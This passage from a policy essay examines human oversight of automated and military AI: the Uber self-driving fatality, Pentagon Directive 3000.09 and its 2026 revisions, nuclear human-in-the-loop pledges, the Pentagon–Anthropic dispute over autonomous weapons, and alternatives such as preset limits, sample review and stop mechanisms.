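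A later case shows how hard it can be to divide blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber relied on the driver for emergency braking and had recently cut the crew from two people to one. The driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed both the driver's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against "automation complacency". Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

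The driver bore some blame, because watching the road was her job. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and punishing her did not make it easier for the next driver. The threat of blame may not make reviewers more careful either, since telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect in Mosier and colleagues' experiment. Holding managers responsible for the workload and equipment they choose would be fairer and probably more effective.

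### What the Pentagon means by human judgment

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording dates from 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous.

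Human judgment in this sense requires a person to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon can then operate without a human in the loop (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive therefore assumes that people can make good judgments before an attack, when they usually have more time.

For that stage, the policy requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the period and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. Its controls must be easy to understand, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks do not, which suggests policymakers doubted a person could approve every shot in time.

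The 2023 text does not mention automation bias or set a minimum time for decisions. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. These weapons attack only targets an operator has selected, although software may find, identify and rank the targets. A weapon whose operator approves hundreds of recommended targets without checking them can therefore face less scrutiny than one that fires by itself within narrow limits. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that target-selection software should itself count as a weapon system.

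In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A Senate committee has also approved a draft law that would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Armed forces would have to record how systems choose targets and report near misses to a central repository, which could supply some of the missing evidence on how often reviewers catch errors. The Pentagon would also have to assess how AI affects soldiers' essential skills, the concern Bainbridge raised about plant operators. The House version is less detailed, and the Arms Control Association considers it uncertain whether the Senate text will pass.

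Targeting doctrine is moving from human approval towards human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that the Pentagon did not publish. The revised doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones, in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for ethical guidelines, but leaves them to be written later.

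Practice also does not always follow written policy. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their monitoring plans may still improve.

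### Nuclear pledges and international talks

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this promise to the people who interpret warnings before the president sees them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement is narrower. They affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which a president would satisfy even by approving a launch based on a machine's false alarm.

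NSPM-11 rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from the steps covered by the 2022 promise. Nothing in the new memorandum's public text permits automated launch. The Senate draft would prohibit the use of AI in any decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation, but not in choosing nuclear targets.

More than 50 governments, though not China's or Russia's, have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023). It is not legally binding, but it calls for training to reduce automation bias among people who use military AI or approve its use. An early version included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, which the final version omits.

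In 2019, governments at the United Nations agreed on 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the negotiating group added that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The group had until the end of 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement, but it works by consensus, so a single government can block a stricter text. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the US position in these talks, according to CNAS (2023), while campaigners want the stronger standard of "meaningful human control".

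| Rule or pledge | Mentions automation bias? | Minimum time for review? | Information for the reviewer | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | No | System's abilities, limits and output | Override or stop |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | Not specified in the article | Human intervention in some cases |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | No | System status | Activate or deactivate functions |
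| US nuclear promise (2022) | No | No | Not specified | Human in the loop |
| US–China statement (2024) | No | No | Not specified | Human control over nuclear use |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | No | Training on abilities and limits | Ability to deactivate systems |
| UN guiding principles (2019) | No | No | Not specified | Human responsibility |

The lack of a minimum review time is partly reasonable, since the time needed depends on the case. But a rule could require organisations to measure how long a proper check takes and to assign enough staff to do it. Without such a rule, a government can keep its promise of human control while giving reviewers too little time to exercise that control.

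### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" armed force. In its strategy memo, it accepted that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI that does not yet reliably do what people intend. It also called for contracts that allow the military to put AI to "any lawful use".

Anthropic supplied its Claude models for the Pentagon's classified networks but refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

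Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to allow. A Pentagon official also told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. NSPM-11 later required agencies to ensure that no company could disable or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on.

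The Pentagon is right that a supplier's veto could be dangerous. A system that stopped working during a battle could get people killed, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But the assurance about current practice doesn't settle what a contract should allow. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. Amodei's claim about reliability could be tested for each weapon, and the results may change as models improve.

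Neither position would be much help to a reviewer who has too little time. If Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision in the Minab strike, the strike met Anthropic's condition on the use of force and matched the Pentagon's description of its own practice.

Some newer Pentagon rules treat delay as a danger. In a September 2026 memo, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. Cutting duplicate safety reviews is sensible when drones are already attacking bases. But the memo requires a signed explanation for each rejected request and not for approvals, so busy reviewers may find it easier to say yes. The memo covers approval to field equipment and does not change the rules for using it in operations.

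### Alternatives to approving each action

People can set limits before the machine starts. A commander might allow a ship's defences to fire automatically for one hour, within a certain area, and only at objects faster than any airliner. The speed threshold would have protected Iran Air Flight 655 without anyone having to interpret a radar track in four minutes, but it would also leave the crew to deal with slow drones by hand. Like circuit breakers in financial markets, preset limits suit fast systems because they take effect without anyone having to react. They fail when conditions change or when the people who wrote them overlooked something. For example, a list of approved buildings is only as accurate as the database used to compile it.

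Reviewing a sample gives people time to check each case properly. Suppose an insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims a month and the insurer can pay for 100 hours of review. Staff could spend 36 seconds on every claim or 20 minutes on each of 300 chosen at random. If a thorough check finds no errors in those 300, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the AI errs in less than 1% of claims. However, most individual errors get through. If the AI errs in 2% of claims, the sample will contain about six mistakes, and the other 194 or so will reach customers. Sampling therefore suits decisions that an organisation can reverse, particularly when many errors have the same cause. A missile strike can't be reversed, so reviewing a sample afterwards could only help to prevent the next mistake.

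A supervisor with the power to stop the machine can limit a failure, but only if the harm develops slowly enough. The number of actions that go ahead before the stop is roughly

actions per second × supervisor's reaction time in seconds

If a defence system fires a missile every five seconds and the supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, the system will have fired about six missiles. Requiring new authorisation after every two missiles would limit the number to two, however inattentive the supervisor was. A stop button is much more useful for an AI that sends a few hundred letters a day, because a manager who reads the first complaints can still stop the rest.

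Governments can change how much time there is to decide in a nuclear crisis. Survivable weapons and procedures like the Soviet preliminary command make waiting less dangerous. These measures can be expensive and hard for a rival to verify, but they give a reviewer the chance to discover a false alarm. A promise to keep a human in the loop does not give that chance if the human has only a few minutes.
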